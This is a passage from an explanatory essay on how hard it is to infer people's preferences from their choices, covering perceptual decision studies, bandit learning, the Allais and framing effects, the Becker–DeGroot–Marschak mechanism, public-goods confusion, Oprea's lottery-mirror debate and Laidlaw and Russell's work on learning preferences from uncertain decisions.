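Some of the best evidence that people can choose well comes from perception and movement. In 2002, the psychologists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and touch. The best strategy is to take a weighted average of the two impressions, with each weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of that impression's error. If touch's errors are twice as large as vision's, vision should get 80% of the weight. When Ernst and Banks made the image noisier, people relied more on touch, by about as much as the formula implies they should. Julia Trommershäuser and colleagues had people point rapidly at a target that overlapped a penalty area. The best place to aim depends on how much a person's hand wobbles, and people aimed close to the best place for their own wobble.

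A simple rule of thumb can sometimes do nearly as well as the best strategy, so good performance doesn't show how people decide. In *A Detailed Comparison of Optimality and Simplicity in Perceptual Decision Making*, Shen and Ma (2016) used a visual task in which the best rule is complicated and makes different predictions from simple ones. The best rule explained people's choices well, and none of the simple rules they tried did. However, several complicated rules that performed slightly worse at the task fitted the data equally well. This uncertainty hardly matters for inferring preferences, since someone who follows a nearly optimal rule will usually choose the same option as someone who follows the best one.

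These tasks are hard to describe mathematically but easy for people, perhaps because people practice looking and reaching all their lives. This suggests that an experimenter who wants people to choose well should care more about how familiar a problem is than about how simple it is mathematically.

People do worse in other perceptual tasks. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, review the evidence and find departures from the optimum in virtually every class of task. They also reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Each person completed four sessions of 480 judgments on separate days. Both answers were equally likely to be right, so there was no reason to favour either, but in 57 of the 68 sessions the person gave one answer significantly more often than the other.

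Some of these biases may have been small, since 480 judgments are enough to detect a bias of about five percentage points. But they were fairly stable from one day to the next, so the observer can't treat them as random noise. They also varied between people, and in studies of this kind the group average often looks close to optimal, so an experimenter who checks only the average could miss that almost nobody chooses well.

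Randomising which button means which answer does not remove a bias towards one of the answers themselves. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed another study, in which subjects learned which button to press only after they had seen the stimulus, and 12 of the 21 subjects still favoured one direction of motion.

Some other remedies have side effects. Paying more for correct answers should not change which answer is best, but Rahnev and Denison cite studies in which higher rewards or punishments made people more inclined to report seeing a target. Adding a penalty for wrong answers also made people worse at adjusting to unequal payoffs. When experimenters mixed trials that called for different standards of evidence, people seemed to use a single compromise standard for all of them, although there is some dispute about how to measure this. Experimenters who mix different questions in a session to stop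 people remembering their answers may therefore introduce a new error.

In most of the studies that Rahnev and Denison cite, people also adjust too little when one answer is more likely or pays more: they shift towards it, but not far enough. Some studies find that they fall further short when the odds or payoffs are more lopsided. People may adjust too little because the best strategy is hard to find when nearby ones earn almost as much. If so, the errors would lose them little money, but could still mislead an observer who draws conclusions from their choices.

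It is also unclear how many of these departures are errors. When experimenters reward people for getting as many right answers as possible in a fixed time, people usually spend longer on each one than would earn them the most money. They may be misjudging the time, or they may care about being right and accept less money for it. The experimenter knows which answers are correct and how much each one pays, but still has to guess what the subject wants.

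For reasons like this, Rahnev and Denison argue that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal and build models of how people actually decide. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) link the complexity of people's perceptual representations to limited mental resources and the demands of the task. On that view, the same person could do well in one simple experiment and badly in a similar one.

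### Small problems that require learning

People make more revealing mistakes when they have to learn as they go. Zhang and Yu's *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* studies a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward. An unfamiliar option may turn out to be better, but trying it uses up a turn that could have gone to the best option found so far.

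Zhang and Yu analysed data from 451 people at the University of Amsterdam, who each played 20 games. Every game had four options and lasted 15 turns. Each option's chance of paying out stayed fixed throughout the game, and subjects were told that the computer drew these chances only once. The screen showed every past success and failure, so subjects didn't have to remember them.

Zhang and Yu compared several models by how well they predicted each choice. In the best one, the player differs from an optimal player in two ways. First, she believes that an option's chance of paying out might change at any moment. Suppose she starts with an estimate of about 50% and raises it to 71% after three wins in a row. If she believes there is a 20% chance that the option has since been reset, her estimate for the next turn is 0.8 × 71% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 67%. She treats the earlier results as partly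 out of date, even though they are still valid and shown on the screen.

The players in the model were also partly short-sighted. They valued each option by its likely immediate payoff plus the benefit of what they would learn from trying it once, as if they would never explore again. A perfect planner would consider all later opportunities to explore. An observer who assumed that the real players believed their instructions and planned perfectly might interpret their extra switching as a taste for variety.

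These mistakes didn't hurt performance much. Of the simpler strategies that Zhang and Yu tested, the one that best described people also came closest to optimal performance. They note that this kind of short-sighted planning is exactly optimal in some special cases, including games with only two options. Cutting the number of options from four to two could therefore remove the planning error, but it wouldn't correct a player's belief that the machines keep changing.

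That belief may be reasonable from the player's point of view, since most things outside a laboratory do change, and a player who doubts the instructions has a good reason to keep checking. Earlier studies reported that people explore badly. Acuña and Schrater respond in *Bayesian Modeling of Human Sequential Decision-Making on the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* with a model that makes more realistic assumptions about people's knowledge and limitations.

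### Single choices between gambles

A single choice between two gambles needs no learning or planning, but people still make choices that an expected-utility model can't explain. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 72 people answered two hypothetical questions:

| Question | Option 1 | Option 2 | Majority choice |
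|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | Option 1 (82%) |
| B | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | Option 2 (83%) |

Let getting nothing have a utility of zero. Someone who chooses option 1 in question A must satisfy:

u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(2,400)

0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500)

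But choosing option 2 in question B requires 0.33·u(2,500) to be larger than 0.34·u(2,400). No utility function allows both. Random noise doesn't explain the pattern either, because it would move each percentage towards 50% without creating large majorities in opposite directions.

It is debatable whether people who choose this way are making a mistake. They may value certainty for its own sake and accept a lower expected payoff to get it. Choi and colleagues point out that the axiom they test doesn't require expected utility, so someone could be perfectly consistent on budget lines and still show the Allais pattern. An observer who used the expected-utility formula would then misread that person's preferences, even though the person had chosen well.

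Framing effects are harder to defend as preferences. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose to save 200. A second group of 155 chose between the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% chose the certain option. Since the outcomes were the same, at least one group's answers must partly reflect the wording. The experiment doesn't show which group's answers were closer to what people wanted, and an observer who had seen only one group would have seen no sign of a problem.

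Some of these errors may arise because people aren't sure what to choose. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured how unsure people were about which decision was best for them. In experiments on risky choices, beliefs and economic forecasts, people who were less sure reacted too little to differences in probability, and their answers moved towards the middle. The same thing happened when the experimenters made the problem more complex.

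In a column about this research, Enke and Graeber suggest that people who don't quite understand a situation treat uncertain odds as if they were 50:50. They mention that in 2011 intelligence officers gave Barack Obama estimates ranging from 30% to 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound, and Obama replied that it was a coin flip.

An invented example shows what this would do to measurements of risk aversion. Suppose a subject cares only about her average payoff, but gives 80% weight to the stated probability and 20% weight to 50:50. She is offered various chances of winning £20:

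| Stated chance | Chance she acts on | Her valuation | Implied a | How she looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | £3.60 | 1.34 | risk-seeking |
| 50% | 50% | £10.00 | 1.00 | risk-neutral |
| 90% | 82% | £16.40 | 0.53 | risk-averse |

The observer would infer three different attitudes to risk from one person whose attitude never changed, and only the inference from the 50% gamble would be right. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Graeber link cognitive uncertainty to several well-known anomalies, including the tendency to seek risk at some probabilities and avoid it at others. Ryan Oprea has found similar patterns in "lotteries" with no risk, although other economists dispute what his subjects understood.

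Cognitive uncertainty also seems to affect choices over time. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, report that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This suggests that some impatient choices were poor guides to what people wanted, though nervous people may just be more willing to take advice. A similar problem arises when people update their beliefs. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) explain that, under Enke and Graeber's model, people who struggle to apply Bayes' rule may rely more on a mental default.

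### Choosing which tasks to trust

People are more likely to choose well when a task is familiar, has only two options and doesn't require them to learn or plan. It also helps if the options differ enough in value that a mistake means a significant loss, and if the probabilities are close to 50%. Reasonable evidence supports each feature separately, but none of these studies shows that people would avoid systematic error in a task with all of them. Most people were still biased in the tilt task, which had two options and needed no planning.

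These features also limit what an observer can learn. A choice between £5 and £20 is easy, but almost everyone prefers £20, so the observer learns very little about the person from it. Questions are often most informative when the subject finds the options nearly equal, which is also when a small bias is most likely to change the answer.

An experimenter can find some errors without knowing the subject's preferences in detail, by assuming only that she prefers more money to less, or that she doesn't care how a question is worded, and looking for choices that violate the assumption. The experimenter can also ask how sure she is and give less weight to answers she is less sure of. But Rahnev and Denison report that people tend to be overconfident in difficult tasks and underconfident in easy ones, so an experimenter who relied on confidence could keep some of the worst answers and throw out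 good ones.

None of these checks would detect the pessimist who overweights the worse outcome. She prefers more money, her choices never conflict, and she may feel sure about them. To decide whether she dislikes disappointment or misjudges the odds, the experimenter needs other evidence, such as what she says about her chances. This is one case of a general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who proved that we can't separate preferences from errors by observing behaviour alone.

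## Do subjects understand the game they are asked to play?

A subject who knows what she wants and chooses carefully can still mislead the observer if she misunderstands the experiment. This is rarely a problem with familiar decisions. Someone buying a coffee already knows that she will give up the money and get the coffee. In a laboratory, the experimenter makes up the rules and may have only a few minutes to teach them. These rules, which economists call the game form, link the actions of the subject and any other players to outcomes.

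When a subject misunderstands the rules, her choices reveal her preferences over the outcomes she thinks are on offer, not the real ones. Suppose she presses a red button because she thinks it pays her £10, when it actually pays her £2 and gives £8 to a stranger. An observer who assumes that she understood the instructions will conclude that she is generous. Explaining the rules may not prevent this mistake, because the subject may misunderstand the explanation.

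Incentive-compatible tasks can make the problem worse. Their rules reward honest answers, but they often work like nothing else in the subject's life.

### A card worth two dollars

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a way to find out how much an object is worth to someone. In the seller's version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, the subject owns the object and names the lowest price she would accept for it. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells the object at the drawn price; otherwise she keeps it. The mechanism is a shorter version of the price list, because she names her switching point instead of answering every row.

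Suppose the object is a card that the experimenter will exchange for $2, and the drawn price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $6. Her best asking price is $2 because, as with the price list, she gains nothing by bargaining. If she asked for $3 and the drawn price were $2.50, she would keep a $2 card when she could have had $2.50. If she asked for $1 and the drawn price were $1.50, she would sell a $2 card for $1.50.

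Now suppose she thinks that she will receive her own ask if she sells, as she would at a market stall. If she asks for p dollars, the drawn price is higher than that with probability 1 − p/6, and she expects to receive p. Otherwise, she keeps the card. She therefore thinks her average payoff is:

p(1 − p/6) + 2p/6 = 4p/3 − p²/6

This is highest where its slope, 4/3 − p/3, is zero, so she asks for $4.

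| Ask | Average payoff she expects | Average payoff under the real rules |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2.00 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $2.50 | $3.25 |
| $4 | $2.67 | $3.00 |
| $5 | $2.50 | $2.58 |

Her mistake costs her 33 cents on average, and an observer who takes her ask at face value will think the card is worth $4 to her, double its real value. Higher stakes wouldn't help, because with a $20 card and prices of up to $60 she would ask for $40.

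In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) ran a classroom experiment with cards worth $2 each. Most valuation experiments can't check subjects' answers, but here the experimenters knew that a card should be worth $2 to everybody. Each student wrote down an asking price, then uncovered the posted price on the back of the card. Only 41 of 245 students asked for an amount within five cents of $2.

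The asks tended to be too high, and they rose with the highest possible price, M. A student who expected to receive her own ask would behave this way. She would ask for (M + 2)/2, which is $4 when M is $6 and $5 when M is $8. Some students' answers to a follow-up question also fit this misunderstanding. Cason and Plott concluded that some students had mistaken the mechanism for a first-price auction, in which the winner trades at the price she named.

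Their argument cast doubt on the endowment effect, a well-known finding about preferences in which people who own an object usually ask for more money to give it up than other people will pay to get it. Many economists explain this gap by saying that ownership changes how much a person wants the object. Cason and Plott's students had no reason to feel attached to a card worth $2, but their high asks looked just like those of attached owners.

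Later experiments have confirmed that people do badly at this task, but cast doubt on the explanation. In *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the original results. They also ran closely related versions of the task and found that the auction misunderstanding couldn't explain the choices in all of them.

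Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, had 269 students in Athens state an asking price for a card worth €5. About half faced the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules, and the rest received their own ask if they sold. Prices ran from €0 to €8, so the best ask was €5 under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules and €6.50 for students who received their own ask. Before stating their asks, the students memorised either one letter or six. If people confuse the two games because the mechanism is hard to think about, the students who memorised six letters should have confused them more often. Drichoutis and Nayga found no sign of this confusion. Instead, those students' choices looked close to random under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules, while the extra letters had little effect on students who received their own ask.

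Random answers can also produce asks that are too high. If students who don't understand the task pick any number between $0 and $8, they will ask for $4 on average, twice what a $2 card is worth. With Drichoutis and Nayga's €5 card, the same guessing gives an average of €4, which is too low, while a student who expected to receive her own ask would still ask for too much. Their card therefore made it easier to distinguish random guessing from that misunderstanding. But they deliberately gave students no practice and didn't explain the selling rules until the task began, so their students may have been more confused than most.

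An observer should care which explanation is right. If a subject is consistently playing a different game, the observer can work backwards from her ask to her value, but if she is guessing, her ask contains no information about it. An observer using a softmax model won't automatically detect this, because in that model answers far from the truth are less likely than answers close to it.

### Does confusion explain the endowment effect?

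Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, tested Cason and Plott's explanation on subjects who had shown that they understood the rules. They let students in Zurich buy or sell a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs. They replaced the single ask with a list of 21 prices, each shown with what the student would end up with if they traded at that price. The students also had to calculate their payoff at every price before their choices became final.

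This time, 70.5% of the students chose the best switching point. This figure isn't quite comparable with Cason and Plott's 16.7%, because the list used whole francs and any switch between 8 and 9 counted as correct. Still, the errors were no longer clearly biased in one direction, which is a considerable improvement for an observer who treats mistakes as noise.

The students then traded a box of chocolates under the same rules. Bartling and colleagues compared everyone with the 58% who had switched at the best point for the card and got both sets of payoff calculations right at the first attempt:

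| Group | Average buyer's price | Average seller's price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 4.78 francs | 8.62 francs | 3.84 francs |
| Passed every check | 4.63 francs | 7.65 francs | 3.02 francs |
| Failed at least one | 5.00 francs | 9.91 francs | 4.91 francs |

Confusion may have widened the gap, although the difference between the two groups of sellers was only marginally significant. Sellers who clearly understood the rules still wanted about 65% more than buyers would pay. Cason and Plott showed that confusion can produce what looks like an endowment effect, but this experiment makes it unlikely that confusion is the whole explanation. It doesn't show whether the remaining gap reflects a preference. A seller who understands the rules might still ask a high price out of bargaining habit, or because she isn't sure how much she likes the chocolates.

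### Kindness and confusion

Misunderstanding can also look like concern for other people. Economists often study cooperation with public-goods games. Suppose four players each have £10 and can put any amount of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally, so each £1 a player puts in returns 50p to every player, including her. She loses 50p, and the other three gain £1.50 between them.

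If she values £1 for another player as much as £w for herself, she should contribute when 1.5w is greater than 0.5, which means w is above a third. An observer who sees her contribute will conclude that £1 for someone else is worth at least 33p to her. But she may mistakenly think that she will get back £2 for every £1 she puts in, in which case she would contribute even if she cared only about her own earnings.

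In 1995, James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion by changing how he paid players. In one version of the game, their pay depended on how their earnings ranked within the group. Contributing then lowered a player's rank and couldn't make the group richer, so anyone who still contributed was probably confused. Rankings might also make people more competitive, so he ran another version in which players saw their ranks but received the usual payments. He concluded that about 75% of subjects were cooperative on average, and that about half of these were confused while the rest understood the incentives and were being kind.

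In 2002, Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban used a more direct test, in which people knew they were playing with computers. Nobody else could benefit from a contribution, so players had no reason to contribute out of kindness. By comparing these games with games among people, Houser and Kurzban attributed roughly half of the usual cooperation to confusion.

Researchers had divided players into selfish types, who contribute nothing, and conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. They took the second pattern as evidence that many people care about fairness. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West cast doubt on this conclusion when they found the same types among people playing with computers. People who misunderstood how to make the most money also tended to contribute more, and the standard test questions didn't guarantee that a player understood the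 game. A conditional cooperator may simply think that contributing is profitable when everyone else does it.

These comparisons could overstate confusion, because people sometimes treat machines as if they were people. A player who is used to returning favours might match a computer's contribution out of habit, even though she knows the computer can't benefit. She would be making a mistake in the computer game, but her choices among people could still reflect a real preference for fairness. Even so, an observer who counts every contribution as kindness will overestimate how kind players are.

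Habits also come from particular institutions. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and his colleagues described some results from economic games they had organised in fifteen small-scale societies, including the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya. When Orma players heard the rules of a public-goods game, they quickly recognised it as *harambee*, the local practice of collecting contributions for projects such as schools and roads. They called it the harambee game and contributed generously.

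The Orma players may have understood the payments very well, so it would be unfair to call this confusion. In a real harambee, neighbours have expectations about who should give and how much. If players brought those expectations into the game, their contributions could reflect the value of a good reputation in the village. An observer who considered only the money in the pot would miss this.

The same project ran the ultimatum game among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Some Au and Gnau players refused offers of more than half. The researchers connected this with a local custom in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it. Under the experimenter's rules, refusing a generous offer from an anonymous partner looks like a needless loss, but it makes sense if the player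 is thinking of a game in which the giver can later ask for something in return.

### Lotteries without risk

Gambles seem easier to explain than auctions or common pots, but economists have recently disputed whether people can value even gambles correctly. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) compared lotteries with "deterministic mirrors". In one of his lotteries, ten of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, and the subject receives the contents of one box chosen at random. In its mirror, the boxes are the same, but the subject receives their total contents divided by 100. She therefore gets exactly $2.50, and her attitude to risk shouldn't matter.

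Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain choices like those in the Allais problem, predicts that people will value a 10% chance of $25 at more than $2.50 and a 90% chance at less than $22.50. Oprea found both patterns in the lotteries, but also in the mirrors. Subjects who made the largest such errors in the mirrors tended to show the patterns more strongly in the lotteries. He concluded that much of what economists had treated as an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated object is worth.

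If he is right, an observer who fits a utility function to people's valuations of simple gambles is partly measuring their mistakes. But his subjects may have misunderstood the task itself. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data and found that 75% of the subjects had made at least one error in the comprehension questions. One question described 50 boxes containing $16 each and 50 empty boxes, and asked for the chance of receiving $16. The answer is 50% for the lottery and zero for the mirror, which always pays $8. Subjects who made no errors largely valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

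On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25 more than 90% of it. In earlier studies, about 3% did. Among Oprea's subjects who had passed every comprehension question, the figure was 12.4%.

He points out that careless answers can imitate prospect theory. If a subject picks a number between $0 and $25 without thinking, she will probably overvalue the 10% mirror, because most of the scale is above $2.50, and undervalue the 90% mirror, because most of the scale is below $22.50. Suppose 80% of subjects value both mirrors correctly and 20% pick any number on the scale:

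| Mirror | Correct value | Average valuation | Median valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |

The average answer shows the pattern prospect theory predicts, but the median answer shows no error. This helps explain why the two sides disagree about the same data.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that his critics got their result by switching from averages to medians. In the averages, even subjects who made no errors on the comprehension questions show the pattern in the mirrors. He adds that about three-quarters of all incorrect valuations err in the direction prospect theory predicts. These are fair points about his data, but they don't rule out guessing, which can also produce errors mostly in one direction. In the invented example, 90% of the guesses about the first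 mirror are too high.

Oprea has a better argument about the comprehension questions. He wrote them to teach the rules, and subjects could try as often as they liked and had no reward for answering correctly the first time. Errors about the mirrors fell by more than half during the questions, and only 10% of subjects consistently answered as if the mirrors were lotteries. Subjects who made more errors on the questions also made larger errors in both the lotteries and the mirrors, by about the same amount, whereas mistaking mirrors for lotteries would have affected only the mirrors.

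This makes it doubtful that most subjects were playing the wrong game in Cason and Plott's sense. Many of them seem to have put little effort into a tedious task. Oprea counts this lack of effort as part of his explanation, since people may take shortcuts because a problem is hard, whereas Simonsohn calls it measurement error. Both agree that such errors can look like preferences and that experimenters have paid too little attention to them, but they disagree about how common the errors were in decades of earlier experiments on risk. Oprea's subjects may be a poor guide to that because they were much less coherent than the subjects in those experiments.

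It may help to ask people a simpler question, such as whether they would choose $2.50 for certain or a 10% chance of $25, instead of asking for a valuation. Guessing then pushes the results towards an even split, and a softmax model can treat it as noise. Data Colada describes a new experiment of this kind by George Wu, one of Oprea's critics. People took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, though only about half chose the 10% lottery. The mirrors showed no such difference. This suggests that some of the pattern in lotteries is a real response to risk, although it could still be a systematic error about probabilities.

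### Quizzes and exclusions

Researchers can address misunderstanding by testing subjects on the rules and excluding those who fail, but this changes who is in the sample. In the chocolate experiment, Bartling and colleagues found that students with higher scores on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, were more likely to pass all the comprehension checks. Drichoutis and Nayga cite research in which people with higher cognitive ability were more patient and more willing to take risks. If the checks select for ability, they will also tend to select for patience and willingness to take risks.

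Suppose half of a population would pass a comprehension quiz about the task. If everyone understood the task, 70% of this half and 40% of the other half would choose to wait for a larger payment. The true figure for the population is therefore 55%, but an experimenter who excludes everyone who fails the quiz will report 70%. She can't correct the figure just by including them again, because they might have been too confused for their answers to be usable.

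The experimenter also has to decide what counts as failing. Banki and colleagues excluded anyone who had made even one mistake, which left a quarter of the sample. Oprea replies that only 12% of the errors were both in the last question and of the kind someone would make by mixing up the two sets of rules. He reports that if only people who made such errors are excluded, even the median valuation of the mirrors shows the pattern. Since the cut-off can change the conclusion, experimenters should probably choose it before they see the results and also report what happens under other cut-offs.

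### Practice

Another approach is to keep teaching until almost everyone understands. Repetition alone helps a little. In Cason and Plott's experiment, 83% of students missed the best ask at first, and 69% still missed it after seeing the result and trying again. A student who misunderstands the rules, asks for $4 and keeps the card may not have learned anything, because she would also have kept it under the rules she imagined.

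In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained subjects more thoroughly, explaining the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in detail, working through examples and running paid practice rounds before asking them to buy or sell mugs. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared, which suggested that earlier experiments had measured confusion. In 2011, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used similar procedures and found that the gap disappeared for mugs but persisted for lotteries. If the training had removed a general misunderstanding of the rules, it should have closed the gap for both.

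Training may also change the answers of people who already understood. If an experimenter explains why a seller should not exaggerate, the seller might start thinking about what a mug costs in a shop instead of how much she would miss it. Buyers and sellers would then name similar prices, but those prices would be closer to the shop's price than to their own values. A similar problem could arise if AI developers taught the people who compare a system's outputs to choose according to a particular model of preference. The safest training explains how actions lead to payments and avoids examples that resemble the real task, though it is hard to explain why answering honestly is in a subject's interest without suggesting what an honest answer looks like.

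### Rules that are easier to see through

An experimenter can also look for a game that needs less teaching, but short instructions don't guarantee that subjects will understand it. In one guessing game, two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two-thirds of the average wins. If they choose 10 and 40, the average is 25 and two-thirds of that is about 17, so 10 wins. With two players the lower number always wins, so no choice is better than zero, but many people choose something else. Chou, McConnell and colleagues (2025), in *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, attribute this to people not understanding the game form.

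In 2017, Shengwu Li defined more precisely what makes rules easy. A game is strategy-proof if honesty is always at least as good as any other strategy. It is *obviously* strategy-proof if, from the point where honesty and any other strategy first differ, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of the other strategy. A player can then see that honesty is best without going through every case.

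The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism fails this test. A subject might end up with only $2 if she asks for $2, and she might end up with $6 if she asks for $4. To see that $2 is the better ask, she has to compare the two asks at each possible price.

A falling clock removes this step. Suppose a subject holds a card worth $2. The experimenter draws a price between $0 and $6 and seals it in an envelope, and a price on the screen starts to fall from $6. The subject can stop the clock at any time and keep the card, but if the screen reaches the price in the envelope first, she sells at that price. When the screen shows $4, she can wait until $2 without ending up with less than the card is worth. When it shows $1.50, waiting can't give her more than the $2 she would get by stopping. The rules also make it harder for her to believe that she will receive a price she chooses, because she can see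 the price at which she sells.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Li compared a sealed-bid auction with a rising-clock auction that has the same best strategy, and Drichoutis and Nayga note that his subjects followed this strategy at significantly higher rates with the clock. But the observer learns less with a clock. In the example, the price in the envelope is above $2 two-thirds of the time, so the sale usually happens before the subject would have stopped the clock. The observer then knows only that she values the card at less than the sale price, whereas an honest asking price would have revealed her exact value.

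### Inferring the rules that people have in mind

An observer can try to infer a subject's misunderstanding instead of correcting it. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine proposed a way to do this in their 2018 paper *Where Do You Think You're Going?* They assume that a person chooses nearly optimally given her own beliefs about what her actions do, even if those beliefs are wrong. Their algorithm first uses her actions on tasks with known goals to infer the beliefs that would make those actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to interpret her actions on tasks where the goal is unknown.

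The $2 card could serve as the first of these tasks. Suppose a subject asks for $4 when prices run from $0 to $6. The observer knows the card is worth $2, so he can infer that she probably expects to be paid whatever she asks for. He then gives her a mug and draws prices from $0 to $10, and she asks for $7. Under the rules she seems to have in mind, someone who values the mug at v asks for (10 + v)/2, so the observer concludes that the mug is worth $4 to her. If he had assumed she understood the actual rules, he would have concluded that it was worth $7.

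Reddy and his co-authors tested their method in simulations and with 12 people who played a computer game where they had to land a spacecraft. The algorithm estimated how each player thought the controls worked. It then worked out what the player was trying to make the spacecraft do and chose the controls that would do it. Players landed better with this help, which suggests that the algorithm had learned something useful about their beliefs. But 12 people is a small sample, and everyone in the study wanted to land safely, so we can't tell much from the result about whether the method would correctly infer preferences that differ from person to person.

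The method also works only if the subject misunderstands both tasks in the same way. If she works out the real rules after selling the card, and then asks for the $7 that the mug is worth to her, the observer's correction will make his estimate $3 too low.

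## What do simplified tasks leave out?

An observer may learn very little about what a subject wants, even when she understands the rules and chooses well. Experimenters make tasks easy by removing things that cause mistakes, such as unclear outcomes, high stakes, long delays and large numbers of options. But how a person handles these is often the best evidence of what she wants.

### Strength of preference

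Suppose a subject prefers a beach holiday to a camping trip, and a camping trip to staying at home. If the experimenter only offers her guaranteed outcomes, her choices reveal only this order. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 would explain them, and so would 10, 1 and 0. An assistant that books her holidays needs to know which set is right. If the beach resort has a 40% chance of closing and leaving her at home, booking it has an expected utility of 6. That is worse than camping if camping has a utility of 9, but much better if it has a utility of 1.

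An observer who assumes that a subject chooses by the softmax rule can get some idea of how strong her preferences are from how often she makes mistakes. If she picks the beach over camping 73% of the time, and camping over home 95% of the time, the formula implies that the second difference in utility is about three times the first. But this method works less well the more successfully the experimenter prevents mistakes, and if she makes no mistakes, the observer can learn only the order of her preferences.

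People's decisions reveal more about their preferences when they don't know what will happen. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study a person who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions without being sure of the right answer. An observer tries to infer how bad the person thinks each of the two possible mistakes is. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

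Let c be the cost, in the doctor's eyes, of treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and let 1 − c be the cost of failing to treat someone who is. The right decision costs nothing. If the patient's chance of having a heart attack is q, then:

expected cost of treating = c(1 − q)

expected cost of not treating = (1 − c)q

The first is smaller than the second whenever q is greater than c, so the doctor's best policy is to treat every patient whose chance is above c. Here are two doctors with different values:

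| Patient's chance of a heart attack | Doctor with c = 0.1 | Doctor with c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | doesn't treat | doesn't treat |
| 5% | doesn't treat | doesn't treat |
| 20% | treats | doesn't treat |
| 40% | treats | treats |
| 100% | treats | treats |

The doctor with c = 0.1 thinks that missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, while the other thinks it is just over twice as bad. They decide differently only for the patient with a 20% chance. If a perfect test sorted all patients into 0% and 100%, the two doctors would always agree, and the observer could not discover that their values differ.

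Laidlaw and Russell's main theorem gives the number of decisions the observer needs to see. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how often cases near the doctor's threshold come up. The idea behind the proof is simple. The observer needs to see at least one patient just above the threshold, whom the doctor treats, and one just below it, whom she doesn't. If patients' chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to be 95% sure of c to within 0.05. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738. With no uncertainty at all, p is zero, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably find c from any number of decisions.

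The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The doctor and the observer must both know each patient's true chance of a heart attack, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely the case. The doctor must also minimise her expected cost, and people often don't weigh probabilities as this requires. Suppose she pulls probabilities towards 50:50, like the earlier subject who treated a 10% chance as 18%. If her real c is 0.18, she will start treating patients when their chance of a heart attack reaches 10%. The observer will then conclude that she thinks missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, when she thinks it is less than five times as bad.

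The method can still work with some other systematic errors. A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate in a patient's records. If the observer knows this, he can work out each patient's chance from those two measurements alone and find c from about as many decisions as before. If he doesn't know which measurements she uses, he may still be able to find c under some further technical conditions, but he needs many more decisions. Halving the error in his estimate then takes roughly four times as many, instead of twice as many.

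Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer assumes only that the doctor's average cost is close to the minimum, even unlimited data may not identify c. The observer also needs to know something about how her choices fall short of the best ones. A simple task therefore may not reveal people's preferences even if they do fairly well in it.

Simple tasks such as laboratory gambles and price lists can include uncertainty, but they state the odds. People may respond differently to odds they read about than to odds they have learned from experience. For this reason, Laidlaw and Russell suggest that watching people's real decisions could sometimes reveal their preferences more accurately than asking them questions.

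### Combinations

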